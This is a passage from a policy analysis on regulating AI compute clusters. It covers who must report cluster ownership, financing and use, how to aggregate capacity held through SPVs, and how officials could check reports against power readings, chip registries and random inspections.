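The 2024 rules would have added two important names but also caused some confusion. The SPV and the neocloud would each have reported the same cluster of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so an official who added up the notices would have counted its machines twice. The lab would have reported its training run separately. The required questions did not cover where a run took place, so the bureau would have had to ask for the location or match the run to the cluster by its size and date.

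### Does ownership matter if the law applies to developers?

The best objection to worrying about opaque financing is that AI safety law already applies to the party that matters, the AI lab. In California, a lab that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP has the same duties whether it owns the chips, leases them from an SPV or rents them through three other companies. There are few such labs, and most are publicly known. A frontier lab can't easily stay hidden because it needs billions of dollars, scarce engineers and eventually customers.

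Policymakers seem to agree on requiring transparency from AI developers, which doesn't depend on identifying who owns the chips. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology.

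This objection is mostly right about regulating a lab that everyone knows about. If California wants to know how OpenAI manages the risks of a new model, it should ask OpenAI. The names of the SPV and its lenders would add almost nothing. The operator's name would help only if the state wanted to check a compute figure against someone else's records. Small penalties may be a bigger problem. New York can fine a developer $1,000 for each day its ownership statement is missing.

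$1,000 × 365 = $365,000 a year

The fine would pay for about 13 minutes of the computing that Anthropic buys from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Other breaches of the Act carry separate penalties, and a large lab also has to consider its reputation, but the fine alone would be unlikely to persuade a company to name an investor it wanted to keep private.

The objection is weaker when the developer is unknown, because developer laws depend on developers identifying themselves. The main duties in California and New York also begin only at $500 million in revenue, and a start-up can reach the compute threshold long before it earns that much. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on the example's accelerators, which would cost about $138 million at the neocloud's earlier price of $2 an hour.

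69 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $140 million

Reflection AI's contract with SpaceX is worth $150 million a month, so a start-up with a contract that size could pay for such a run every month with investors' money. It would still have some duties as a frontier developer, such as publishing a transparency report when it released the model, but a state might not learn of the model before then.

The rules aimed at clusters and cloud providers would not reliably have found the start-up. It could do the run in 90 days with about 32,000 of the example's chips, a cluster of 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is about a third of the threshold in the 2023 order, so the operator would not have had to report it. The proposed cloud rule would have exempted the start-up if it and its beneficial owners were American. The chips would draw about 41 megawatts, enough for the site to appear on the public list under Warner's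 bill, but it would be one data centre among many, and the list would not show that anyone was training a frontier model there. Finding the start-up would require a KYC rule that also covered domestic customers. The case for that rule is less urgent because few developers could train such a model, but each improvement in algorithms or chips increases their number.

Developer laws are the wrong tool for measuring national capacity, because they produce figures about particular models, while a country's computing power also includes chips that serve finished models, recommend videos or sit idle. Even complete reports from the five leading developers would leave out most of the world's AI compute, since Epoch AI estimates that they used only about 38 per cent of what was operating at the end of 2025. But the objection is partly right here too, because counting clusters requires one report per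 cluster, with its location and speed, which the operator could provide without knowing who the SPV's shareholders are.

Knowing who operates a cluster does little to help officials enforce a halt if they have no power to order one. The laws in California and New York rely mainly on published documents, incident reports and fines. The European Commission can make a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but that is different from stopping a training run in Texas. Federal authority to block unsafe models exists only in the Senate draft.

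If Congress did grant that power, an official would send the order to the lab, and a lab with a business to protect would almost certainly obey, so ownership wouldn't matter. The official would need somebody else if the lab refused, had lost control of its systems, or was in a bankruptcy that left it unclear who was in charge. The SPV couldn't stop the run, but the neocloud could cut the lab off. New York will require each large developer to name three contacts for official inquiries, but no law in the table that is in force now, or will be in January, requires the neocloud to give officials a contact.

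## Drafting a reporting rule for clusters

A new law could require the neocloud, and the companies that back it with money and contracts, to report the cluster to the government. The best starting draft is the cluster rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024, because it defines a cluster in technical terms. The drafter would have to fill most of the rule's gaps on ownership, lenders and customers.

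### What triggers a report

The duty to report could depend on the hardware in the building, the capacity companies have contracted for, or the money they have committed.

The bureau's text in the Federal Register (2024) defines a cluster by its hardware. It covers machines "transitively connected" by links faster than 300 gigabits per second, if their combined theoretical maximum is above 10²⁰ operations per second. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to one cluster even though A and C have no direct link. An inspector can check this by counting chips and tracing cables. The drafter should also name a number format. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice as many in 8-bit, so 60,000 H100s would be below the threshold in 16-bit and above it in 8-bit.

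Companies could easily avoid a money trigger, although it looks simpler. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, companies must notify US competition authorities before closing a large acquisition. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) explains that parties may lawfully price a deal just below the threshold, even if their only reason is to avoid filing. A deal's form can also exempt it. Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of the chip designer Groq and hired its key staff, and neither step required a filing. A money trigger for clusters would also miss larger clusters each year, as the same sum bought more computing power.

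Contracted capacity gives the earliest warning, often years before the chips arrive, but some of the planned data centres will never open. A sensible compromise is to require a full report on installed hardware and a brief advance notice once a company has a binding contract and a site for a cluster that will cross the threshold. The bureau's six-month look-ahead would suit the advance notice.

The 10²⁰ FLOP/s threshold is probably too high, because a start-up could stay below it and still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days on about 32,000 of the example's chips. A threshold of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would cover that cluster. It would also cover more neoclouds, which raises a concern about the cost to small providers, but a company renting out 32,000 chips at $2 an hour would earn about $561 million a year.

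32,000 chips × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $561 million

The bureau's proposal put the limit for a small business in this industry at $47 million. A provider that small could not fill a cluster anywhere near the lower threshold, so the rule would not apply to it even without a special exemption.

*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objected that compute thresholds may miss capable models and burden open-source projects. Omaar is right that some capable models need little compute, and no cluster report would find them. The burden on open-source projects came mostly from the bureau's questions about models. If the rule covered only hardware, a project that rented a few hundred chips would file nothing.

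### Why the cluster should be the unit

Suppose that three SPVs, instead of the two in the first section, own the example cluster, with 40,000 chips each.

40,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for each SPV

If the 10²⁰ threshold applied to each legal owner, nobody would have to report the cluster, although it exceeds the threshold by a fifth. Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10¹⁹ would catch these three SPVs, but the next deal could use five SPVs with 24,000 chips each.

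The usual remedy in competition law is to add up everything that belongs to one ultimate parent, but this fails when there is no such parent. HSF Kramer describes how the British construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in the American company Koppers in 1987, when the filing threshold was $15 million. A new partnership between Beazer and two financial institutions then bought more. None of the three partners held half of the partnership, so it had no ultimate parent and did not file. The authorities sued, and Beazer paid a penalty of $760,000. Their case depended on Beazer's arrangement to buy out its partners later. HSF Kramer argues that two companies with 49 per cent each and an unrelated third with 2 per cent could lawfully use the same gap if they had no plan to change their stakes. Three SPVs with three sets of investors would be in a similar position.

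The HSR rules also contain a general ban on avoidance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010) requires officials to disregard any device whose purpose is to avoid a filing and to apply the law to the substance of the deal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains that the ban applies equally to a device that merely delays the filing. Delay would matter just as much for a cluster that can pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 24 days.

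This ban would not reliably catch the three SPVs either. FTC staff have asked whether a structure's benefit comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. If three groups of lenders each wanted separate collateral, the benefit would come from cheaper loans, and the missing report would be a side effect. HSF Kramer would go further and look for subterfuge and a lack of economic substance, which an ordinary financing would not show. Officials would have to prove a motive in every case, whereas a rule that counts connected machines would not require them to know why there are three SPVs.

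An aggregation rule could therefore read as follows. The wording is an illustration.

1. Accelerators that have links faster than 300 gigabits per second, directly or through other machines, form one cluster, whoever owns or finances them.
2. Accelerators at one site with the same operator form one cluster even if the links between them are slower.
3. A user's capacity includes everything it controls in any cluster, alone or under an agreement with others.
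4. The regulator shall disregard any arrangement whose purpose is to avoid or delay a report.

The first clause resolves the case of the three SPVs. The second prevents an operator from dividing a cluster on paper by slowing one cable between two halls. The second clause will sometimes group machines that could not efficiently train one model together, but that mistake leads only to an unnecessary report.

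Financial regulators have long used something like the third clause. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, limits the speculative positions that traders may hold in some commodity futures, and *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) describes how it adds up accounts to enforce the limit. A trader generally has to count positions whose trading it controls, positions in which it owns at least 10 per cent, and positions held by anyone it acts with under an express or implied agreement. The control and agreement tests carry over well to compute, but the ownership test does not, because Google's stake of roughly 14 per cent in Anthropic would add all of Anthropic's capacity to Google's. The CFTC had the same difficulty with passive investors, and in 2013 it proposed letting owners of between 10 and 50 per cent keep positions separate by filing a notice showing that they did not control the trading. For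 compute, it would be simpler to add up capacity by control and record shareholdings separately.

Only the regulator can apply the third clause fully, since each operator sees only its own customers. Banking law has a close parallel. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* explains that, for the $10,000 reporting rule, a bank adds up a day's cash transactions if it knows they are for the same person. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation* considers a customer who gives $7,000 to each of two agents of one money transmitter. Neither agent knows about the other payment, but the transmitter knows about both, so it can add them up under the knowledge test. Operators are like the two agents, and they need a regulator to add up their transactions as the transmitter does.

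### Who files

The owner knows its investors and lenders, the operator knows the machines, and the user knows what it intends to run. Requiring each to report separately would let officials compare the reports, but it would also recreate the double counting in the 2024 proposal.

The operator should file the main report, because it has staff on site and already tracks the hardware. The EU's data centre energy rule also makes operators responsible for reporting, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*. The operator's report would create an identifier for the cluster. The SPVs, their lenders' trustees, any guarantor and the large users would then send their own parts directly to the regulator under that identifier. That way, the neocloud would not have to vouch for an SPV's beneficial owners, and a reseller would not have to show its customer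 list to a competitor.

For a new cluster, the parties could divide this work in their leases and loan agreements. King & Spalding give similar advice on Senator Warner's data centre bill, suggesting that project agreements allocate reporting duties and that leases and financing documents allow the required disclosures.

Whether companies can avoid the rule by relocating depends mainly on which companies it covers. The 2024 proposal applied to companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and to individuals in the United States. It might not have covered a Singapore company that operated a cluster in Texas through a branch, or an American company that ran a foreign cluster through a foreign subsidiary. Companies can change where they are registered much faster than they can move a power station. The rule should therefore cover every qualifying cluster on US soil, whatever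 the operator's nationality, and every foreign cluster that a US company or its subsidiary operates or uses above a set amount.

Companies could still build new clusters abroad, and the rule would not reach a foreign lab that rents from a foreign operator. Egan and Heim accept this limit for their know-your-customer proposal and recommend that the United States persuade other governments to adopt matching rules. The bureau estimates about 333 hours of paperwork per company, which suggests that reporting alone would seldom decide where to build a cluster worth billions of dollars. Customers who need secrecy have a stronger reason to leave, but confidential filing would weaken that reason unless they want to hide from the government itself.

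### A specimen report

The form below is an illustration with fictional companies. The lab has 85 per cent of the example cluster, instead of all of it, so that the form includes a second large user.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cluster identifier | TX-0001, unchanged if the owner or operator changes |
| Location | One campus in Texas, with the street address and coordinates |
| Chips | 120,000 accelerators of one model, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each in 16-bit arithmetic |
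| Total capacity | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, 153 MW for the computers |
| Title holders | SPV A, SPV B and SPV C, 40,000 chips each |
| Beneficial owners | A: the founder of Fund 1's manager. B: the founder of Fund 2's manager. C: the neocloud's founder, through the neocloud |
| Lenders | Trustee T for A and B, Bank U for C. Each can seize and sell the chips after a default |
| Guarantor | The chip supplier, for the leases from A and B. It can take over either lease if the neocloud defaults |
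| Operator | The neocloud, with a 24-hour contact who can cut off a customer |
| Building and power | The property developer, with a separate lender that can take over the building |
| Users above the reporting line | The AI lab, 102,000 chips until 2030. A cloud reseller, 12,000 chips until 2028 |
| Other users | 6,000 chips in total |
| The lab's position after a default | Its contract survives a takeover of the leases from A and B. It has no such promise for C |
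| Changes expected within six months | None |

An official could learn from this form, but not from a register of title holders, that a default by the neocloud might put 80,000 chips under the chip supplier's lease and leave the other 40,000 with a bank. The lab could then lose a third of the cluster in the middle of a training run, and whoever bought those chips would have 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, enough for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

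The drafter could borrow a definition of beneficial owner from securities law. eCFR's *Determination of beneficial owner* gives the SEC's test for shares. It covers anyone with the power to vote or sell them, directly or indirectly, "through any contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship, or otherwise", and anyone with the right to acquire that power within 60 days. The form should name anyone who owns at least 10 per cent of an SPV, can appoint its managers, or can direct the sale or lease of its chips.

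The reporting threshold for users needs similar care. In the example, a user with 10 per cent of the chips could carry out a run above the EU's compute threshold.

12,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

In a cluster of a million such chips, however, a customer with 9 per cent of them, or 90,000 chips, could pass 10²⁶ FLOP within 33 days without appearing on the form. The reporting threshold should therefore be 10 per cent of the cluster or 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, whichever is smaller. Resellers would apply the same threshold to their own customers.

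The form leaves out rent, interest rates, floor plans, source code and training data, because an official doesn't need them to find out who controls the cluster. It also leaves out serial numbers, which belong in a chip registry.

### Notice when control changes

Quarterly reports, as in the 2024 proposal, are frequent enough to track chip counts but not changes of control. Suppose the neocloud files on 15 July and a new customer takes over the whole cluster the next day. The next report is due on 15 October, 91 days after the takeover. By then the customer could have finished the 90-day run of 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the first section. New York's RAISE Act requires a new statement when ownership of a frontier model changes, and a cluster rule needs a similar requirement for changes in chip ownership, leases and users.

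| Event | Who sends the notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Planned sale of the chips or of control of an SPV | The seller | 30 days before |
| New lease, sublease or customer above the reporting line | The company granting the capacity | Before the user gets access |
| Formal declaration of default | The lender or its trustee | Within two working days |
| Takeover of a lease, or seizure of the chips | The lender or guarantor | Before it acts |
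| Bankruptcy filing by the operator | The operator | Within one working day |

The deadlines are also illustrative. Lenders and guarantors should send their own notices, because an operator that can't pay its rent may have no staff left to send one.

A missed payment should not require a notice. Companies often pay a few days late, and if news of each delay leaked, other lenders could panic and cause the company to fail. Under the eCFR text of the SEC's rule for shares, a lender that holds shares as collateral in the ordinary course of business does not count as their beneficial owner until it has taken the formal steps to declare a default and decided to use its power over the shares. A compute regulator should be notified once the lender has taken those formal steps, so that the regulator has time to find out who will run the machines.

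The rule should also define the date of a sale. In March 2016 Canon paid $6.1 billion for options over Toshiba's medical equipment business, while a special-purpose company bought the voting shares for a nominal price. Canon exercised the options in December, after filing under the HSR Act and receiving clearance. The authorities argued that Canon had been the beneficial owner since March because it already bore the risk of gains and losses. If notice of a chip sale depended only on legal title, a buyer could pay in full and direct the use of the chips for nine months before anyone had to report. The notice should be due before the buyer pays, takes title or gains control of how the chips are used, whichever comes first.

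None of these notices would require the government's approval. Under the HSR Act, parties must wait before they close a reportable deal, and a similar wait for step-in rights would make lenders charge more because their collateral would be harder to recover. Notice without a wait would cost lenders little, but it would give officials no power to block a buyer. To stop a sale they considered dangerous, officials would need separate authority, such as export controls or foreign investment review.

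A notice should be due even if the cluster falls below the threshold as a result. If Bank U seized and removed SPV C's chips, the remaining 80,000 would have 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Under the 2024 proposal, a company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters. These confirmations would help officials notice if the removed chips came back.

### Who sees the reports

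Companies would object that public reports reveal trade secrets. A competitor that knew how many chips a lab had reserved, and until when, could estimate the size and release date of the lab's next model. A landlord could use the end date of a lease to raise the rent. These are fair reasons to keep some fields confidential, but not to hide everything about a site, since neighbours, utilities and planning officials already know about a building that draws 153 megawatts.

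Schmidt and Joyner (2026) report in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that the European Commission added a clause to the EU's energy rule making all information about individual data centres confidential, almost word for word as Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had suggested. Sources close to the Commission said it feared that operators would stop reporting if the data became public. Even with confidentiality guaranteed, only about 770 data centres, 36 per cent of those eligible, had reported, and the Commission considered only 80 per cent of the data reliable. Secrecy was not enough to make operators comply, but the figures can't show whether publication would have made reporting worse.

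Legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause may break EU transparency rules, and one, Kristina Irion, argued that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to scrap the clause. These objections concern environmental data, which the public has a particular legal right to see, so the argument is weaker for a lab's chip reservations.

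A cluster rule could make public the operator's name, the county, a broad capacity range and the date of the last report, and let only the regulator see the rest. Research groups such as Epoch AI could then check their estimates against this list, and anyone could notice a large site that was missing from it.

The confidential file would be valuable to spies and saboteurs, because it would combine addresses, chip counts, customers and emergency contacts for every large cluster in the country. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" in 2024 and asked for advice on storing it, although its draft had companies send their notices by email. Withholding the file from the public does not protect it from hackers, so the regulator should collect no plans of the building or its security systems, store the contacts apart from the technical data, and record every official who opens a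 file. Some risk would remain, and the greatest added danger is probably to customers whose location is not public, since an attacker can already find the largest sites from public sources.

Companies may also worry about what the state will do with the data. The 2024 proposal gives them some reason to, because the bureau's legal basis for collecting it was to learn whether it needed to act so that military suppliers could obtain advanced models. A later government could use the same list to decide whose computing capacity to demand in a crisis, or to put pressure on a lab it disliked. Confidentiality under the Defense Production Act would not prevent this, since it only limits publication and the president can lift it.

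A separate statute could limit use of the data to overseeing AI safety and enforcing export controls, and require a court order for any other use. It could also require a yearly public count of requests from other agencies. These limits would sometimes block a useful exchange, for instance with a tax investigator tracing the same shell company. That seems acceptable, because companies that expect their reports to reach every part of government will look for ways to disclose as little as possible.

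### What penalty applies

Daily fines should grow with the size of the cluster. At $2 an hour per chip, the example cluster earns about $5.8 million a day.

120,000 chips × $2 × 24 hours = $5.76 million

New York's penalty of $1,000 a day would be 0.02 per cent of the cluster's daily rental income. Warner's bill has penalties of up to $50,000 a day for negligence and $100,000 for a knowing failure, but even the higher penalty would be under 2 per cent. A fine of $5 per chip per day would total $600,000, or about a tenth of the rental income, and smaller operators would pay proportionately less. Fixed sums can be too small for large deals. In a competition case, Canon and Toshiba together paid $5 million over a $6.1 billion deal.

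Whoever withheld the information should pay the fine. Fining an SPV would not stop a training run, but it should get the SPV to file a missing ownership form, because lenders who stand to lose money will require the filing before they release the loan. The 2024 proposal's 14 days to correct an incomplete report would be a reasonable grace period for honest mistakes.

### Full public disclosure and limits on SPVs

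The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that campaigns against the rapid expansion of data centres, wants much more disclosure. Its *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) proposes that data centre projects with federal support should list in a public database every company involved before they open, including shell companies, operators or end users, and financiers. They would also disclose each company's ultimate parent and beneficial owners, and update the list every year. A project that failed to disclose this information could lose its permit. Limits and enforcement would apply to a parent together with all its subsidiaries, SPVs and joint ventures.

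The toolkit's list of parties is better than any in current US law. For each of the deals described earlier, it would have listed the tenant, the guarantor (if the law counted it as a financier) and the SPVs' owners together. But the toolkit's financial disclosures include neither chip counts nor step-in rights, and a yearly update would miss most changes of control. Its aggregation clause depends on a common parent, so three SPVs with unrelated investors would still count separately.

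Publishing everything would help journalists, local residents and investors, who have their own interests in these projects. An AI regulator would gain less, since it can see a confidential file anyway. It would benefit mainly because outsiders could spot errors.

The AI Now Institute's *Require Full-Deal Transparency* also calls on federal policymakers to ban public companies from using SPVs to hide data centre investments from their balance sheets, or else to investigate the deals fully. A ban would give shareholders a clearer picture of a company's debts, but it would do little to identify who uses a cluster, because balance sheets do not record workloads. It also would not have applied to Anthropic's June 2026 chip deal, because Anthropic was still private. A company that paid cash instead of using an SPV would leave fewer records with outside lenders. Investigating the deals is the better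 half of the proposal, and a reporting rule would help investigators know where to start.

### Disclosure through lenders, permits and tax relief

Lenders could make disclosure a condition of their loans without any new law. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* describes lenders who check assignment and step-in rights clause by clause before signing, monitor the performance of compute contracts in real time, and can stop further funding if certain events occur. Also requiring borrowers to send the government a cluster report would add little work. But lenders can waive their own conditions, and will be tempted to if they would otherwise lose the deal. Companies that buy chips with their own cash have no lender to satisfy. Loan conditions would therefore be a poor substitute for a reporting law, though they could help enforce one.

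Permitting gives the government leverage because developers need its approval before they can build. But this is too early to identify the users, and the AI Now Institute notes that some developers apply before they have a tenant. A city could require an update before the building opens, but few cities have staff who can check a chip count or read a guarantee. A developer can also choose a neighbouring county that requires less. And officials might never revoke the operating permit of a site that runs hospital software alongside a training job, because the penalty is so drastic.

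Tax relief is a more measured incentive. Bonus depreciation currently lets US companies deduct the full cost of data centre equipment in the first year instead of spreading it over several. Warner's bill would limit this benefit for AI data centres to those that meet a green building standard. Congress could also make it conditional on filing a cluster report. The example cluster's chips would be worth about $4.1 billion at the roughly $34,000 per chip that Megaspeed's imports cost. Deducting that amount in the first year, rather than equally over five years, would be worth about $118 million to the owner, assuming a 21 per cent tax rate and an 8 per cent interest rate.

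Tax saved in total: 120,000 × $34,000 × 21% ≈ $857 million

Value today if spread over five years: $857 million × 0.862 ≈ $739 million

Benefit of deducting everything at once: $857 million − $739 million ≈ $118 million

That is more than three times a year of fines at $100,000 a day. The deduction normally goes to the owner of the equipment, so the condition would put pressure on the SPVs, which are the hardest parties to reach by other means. A company with no taxable profit would gain little from the deduction at first and could ignore the condition, as could any company that valued secrecy at more than $118 million. A regulator would most want to hear from these companies, so the duty to report has to apply whether or not a company claims the deduction.

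## Verifying what companies report

An operator can file every form on time and still misstate how many chips it runs, by mistake or on purpose. To check the number, an official has to compare the report with records that other companies made for their own reasons. For the example cluster, these are the chip supplier's shipping lists, the electricity meter readings and the lenders' delivery records. An inspector can then visit the site to answer any remaining questions.

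### Records outside the operator's control

The supplier knows each chip's serial number and which company it shipped the chip to. That company is often a server assembler, so an official also needs the assembler's records, which link each chip to a server and a final customer. Nvidia may also know the intended users. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that neoclouds must give Nvidia their customers' names and capacity needs before it allocates chips. An official could check whether a neocloud gave Nvidia and the government the same names, but both lists come from the neocloud, so a match would be weak evidence that the names are correct.

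The electricity meter is more independent, because a utility bills for the power it supplies regardless of what the operator tells the government. Some large sites generate part of their own power, so the official needs the site's total consumption as well as its grid bill.

Lenders have good reason to check that their collateral exists. Loans secured on equipment commonly give the lender a right to inspect the machines and the borrower's books, though it is harder to establish how often chip lenders use that right. An official checking a neocloud's report can treat the lender's chip count as excellent evidence if the lender sent somebody to count the chips before releasing the money, but not if it copied the number from the neocloud's inventory.

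Even a careful lender checks only whether any of the chips securing its loan are missing. In the specimen report, Bank U lent against the 40,000 chips that belong to SPV C. It could confirm that all 40,000 are present without learning of another 30,000 in the next hall.

A lender's list of users can also go out of date while its list of chips stays correct. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) describes a GPU server loan that lets CoreWeave reassign capacity to new customers when contracts end, subject to conditions in the loan documents.

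### Reconciling the example cluster

A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, according to Epoch AI, because servers, networking and cooling need power too. If the example's accelerators are rated at 700 watts, like the H100, the data centre draws about 1.4 kilowatts for each one.

120,000 × 1.4 kW = 168 MW

The earlier figure of 153 megawatts covered the computers alone. The rate calculated for CoreWeave would give 177 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses about 1 kilowatt per H100, which would give 120 megawatts. An official should therefore get the site's design figures before drawing strong conclusions from a gap. Peak demand over several weeks is a better guide than the average, because idle chips use less power.

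Suppose the neocloud reports 120,000 installed chips, but the site never draws more than 112 megawatts.

112 MW ÷ 1.4 kW = 80,000 chips

The other 40,000 match SPV C's share, so the most likely explanation is that those chips have arrived but aren't running yet. Epoch AI notes that installation can take weeks or months after delivery. The report called the chips installed, so it would need a correction, but nobody would need to suspect the neocloud of hiding anything. An inquiry would be justified if Bank U had paid for the chips six months earlier and the neocloud couldn't show an inspector where they were.

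Now suppose the site draws 210 megawatts.

210 MW ÷ 1.4 kW = 150,000 chips

The neocloud may have 30,000 unreported chips, enough for a run of 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. It may instead have replaced some of its chips with a newer model. A newer chip rated at 1,000 watts would need about 2 kilowatts in total, so 70,000 replacements would produce the same power reading as 30,000 unreported chips.

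50,000 × 1.4 kW + 70,000 × 2 kW = 210 MW

The reported number of chips would then be right, but the reported computing power would be too low. If each newer chip runs at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the cluster is nearly twice as fast as reported.

50,000 × 10¹⁵ + 70,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ = 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

With 30,000 extra chips of the old type, it would reach only 1.5 × 10²⁰. The upgrade is the more innocent explanation, but it leaves a larger error in the government's figures.

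Electricity use is too crude a measure to reveal smaller errors. A power estimate that is off by 10 per cent could leave 12,000 chips undetected, and those chips could cross the EU's compute threshold within a month. The official has to compare serial numbers to find a gap of that size.

| Discrepancy | Possible innocent cause | Reason for an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier shipped 130,000 chips, but the operator reports 120,000 | Spares, returns, or chips still with an assembler | Nobody can locate the other 10,000 after six months |
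| Power use is far too low | Storage, partial installation or light use | The operator can't produce chips that lenders paid for |
| Power use is far too high | Newer chips, inefficient cooling or other computers | The operator can't explain the load |
| The totals match, but some serial numbers don't | Warranty replacements or clerical errors | The missing numbers appear at another site |
| Two operators report the same chip | The chip moved between their reporting dates | Both say they held it on the same day |
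| Two lenders claim the same chip | A refinancing left an old claim on file | Both loans are still outstanding |

The six-month limit is illustrative. In most of these cases, the official should first ask the operator for an explanation, since a large operator will make many clerical errors. Megaspeed's inventory gap also had several possible explanations.

### A chip registry from manufacture to disposal

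Officials could make these comparisons much faster if a registry already held the serial numbers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Fist and Grunewald that would require companies to report whenever they possessed, transferred or decommissioned a chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose registering each chip when it is made and recording its ownership history, declared use and transfers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a paper trail that starts earlier, with firms documenting how they store and transfer a chip's components.

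A registry covering the example cluster needs separate fields for title, possession, location, lenders' claims and the right to use the chip, because a single "owner" field would not work. The table follows one of SPV C's chips through such a registry.

| Event | What changes in the registry |
|---|---|
| Manufacture | The manufacturer enters the serial number, model and speed |
| Assembly | The assembler takes possession and links the chip to a server |
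| Purchase | SPV C receives title |
| Pledge | Bank U adds its claim, while title and possession stay the same |
| Lease and installation | The neocloud receives possession and the right to use the chip, at site TX-0001 |
| Repossession | Bank U takes possession and the neocloud's right ends, but SPV C keeps title |
| Sale by the bank | The buyer receives title and possession, and Bank U's claim ends |
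| Disposal | A destruction certificate closes the record |

Aircraft finance has a working precedent for a chip registry. An international registry under the Cape Town Convention of 2001 records leases and lenders' claims against individual airframes and engines, identified by serial number. A chip registry would have many more entries, but Bank U could register its claim on all 40,000 chips in one filing.

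A chip registry would not cover all of a lender's collateral. Latham & Watkins (2026) advised on an $8.5 billion loan to CoreWeave secured on computing equipment and a customer contract. The registry could record the claim on the equipment, but the claim on the contract belongs in the cluster report because it may affect who gets the capacity after a default.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that if someone diverts a chip, the latest holder on record should be responsible. For financed chips, the holder should be the company in possession, because the SPV has no staff to guard them. The neocloud would then remain responsible until the registry showed that Bank U had taken the chips, so it would want a repossession recorded promptly, even if the bank was slow to report it.

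Disposals need to be recorded as carefully as sales. If 3 per cent of the chips in the example failed in a year, the operator would remove 3,600 from its racks. It could honestly report them as scrap while a repair firm put some back into use. The registry should keep each chip's record open until somebody other than the operator confirms that the chip has been destroyed.

### Inspections and location checks

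Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a registry without routine verification could become merely symbolic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits would probably be enough, because anyone diverting chips for a frontier training run would need a great many of them. Suppose 1 per cent of the example's chips, or 1,200, are missing, and an inspector asks to see 300 chips picked at random from the registry. The inspector would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the missing chips.

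Chance of finding at least one missing chip: 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If 10 per cent of registered chips were missing, an inspector who chose 50 at random would have a more than 99 per cent chance of selecting at least one missing chip. The inspector must choose from the registry, because a sample from the racks can't include missing chips. To find unregistered chips, the inspector has to choose racks at random and check the serial numbers inside them against the registry. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that random inspections should also check whether the registered owner still controls each chip.

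Inspections should also be random or at very short notice, since a company that knows the date can prepare for it, as Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. On 3 December 2026, the act won the last approval it needed to join the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Under its March text, the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" audits at the approved destination as one method of checking exported chips. The department could require random or short-notice audits in its regulations without waiting for Congress. The act would not cover the example cluster, because the cluster's chips never leave the United States.

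A location check can show, without a site visit, that a chip has moved. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because network delays could also explain it. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes a version that uses response times to indicate which country a chip is in.

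Companies have disagreed about whether this can work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's actions now support Foster's account. On 30 November, it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying a chip's identity and location. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites in person.

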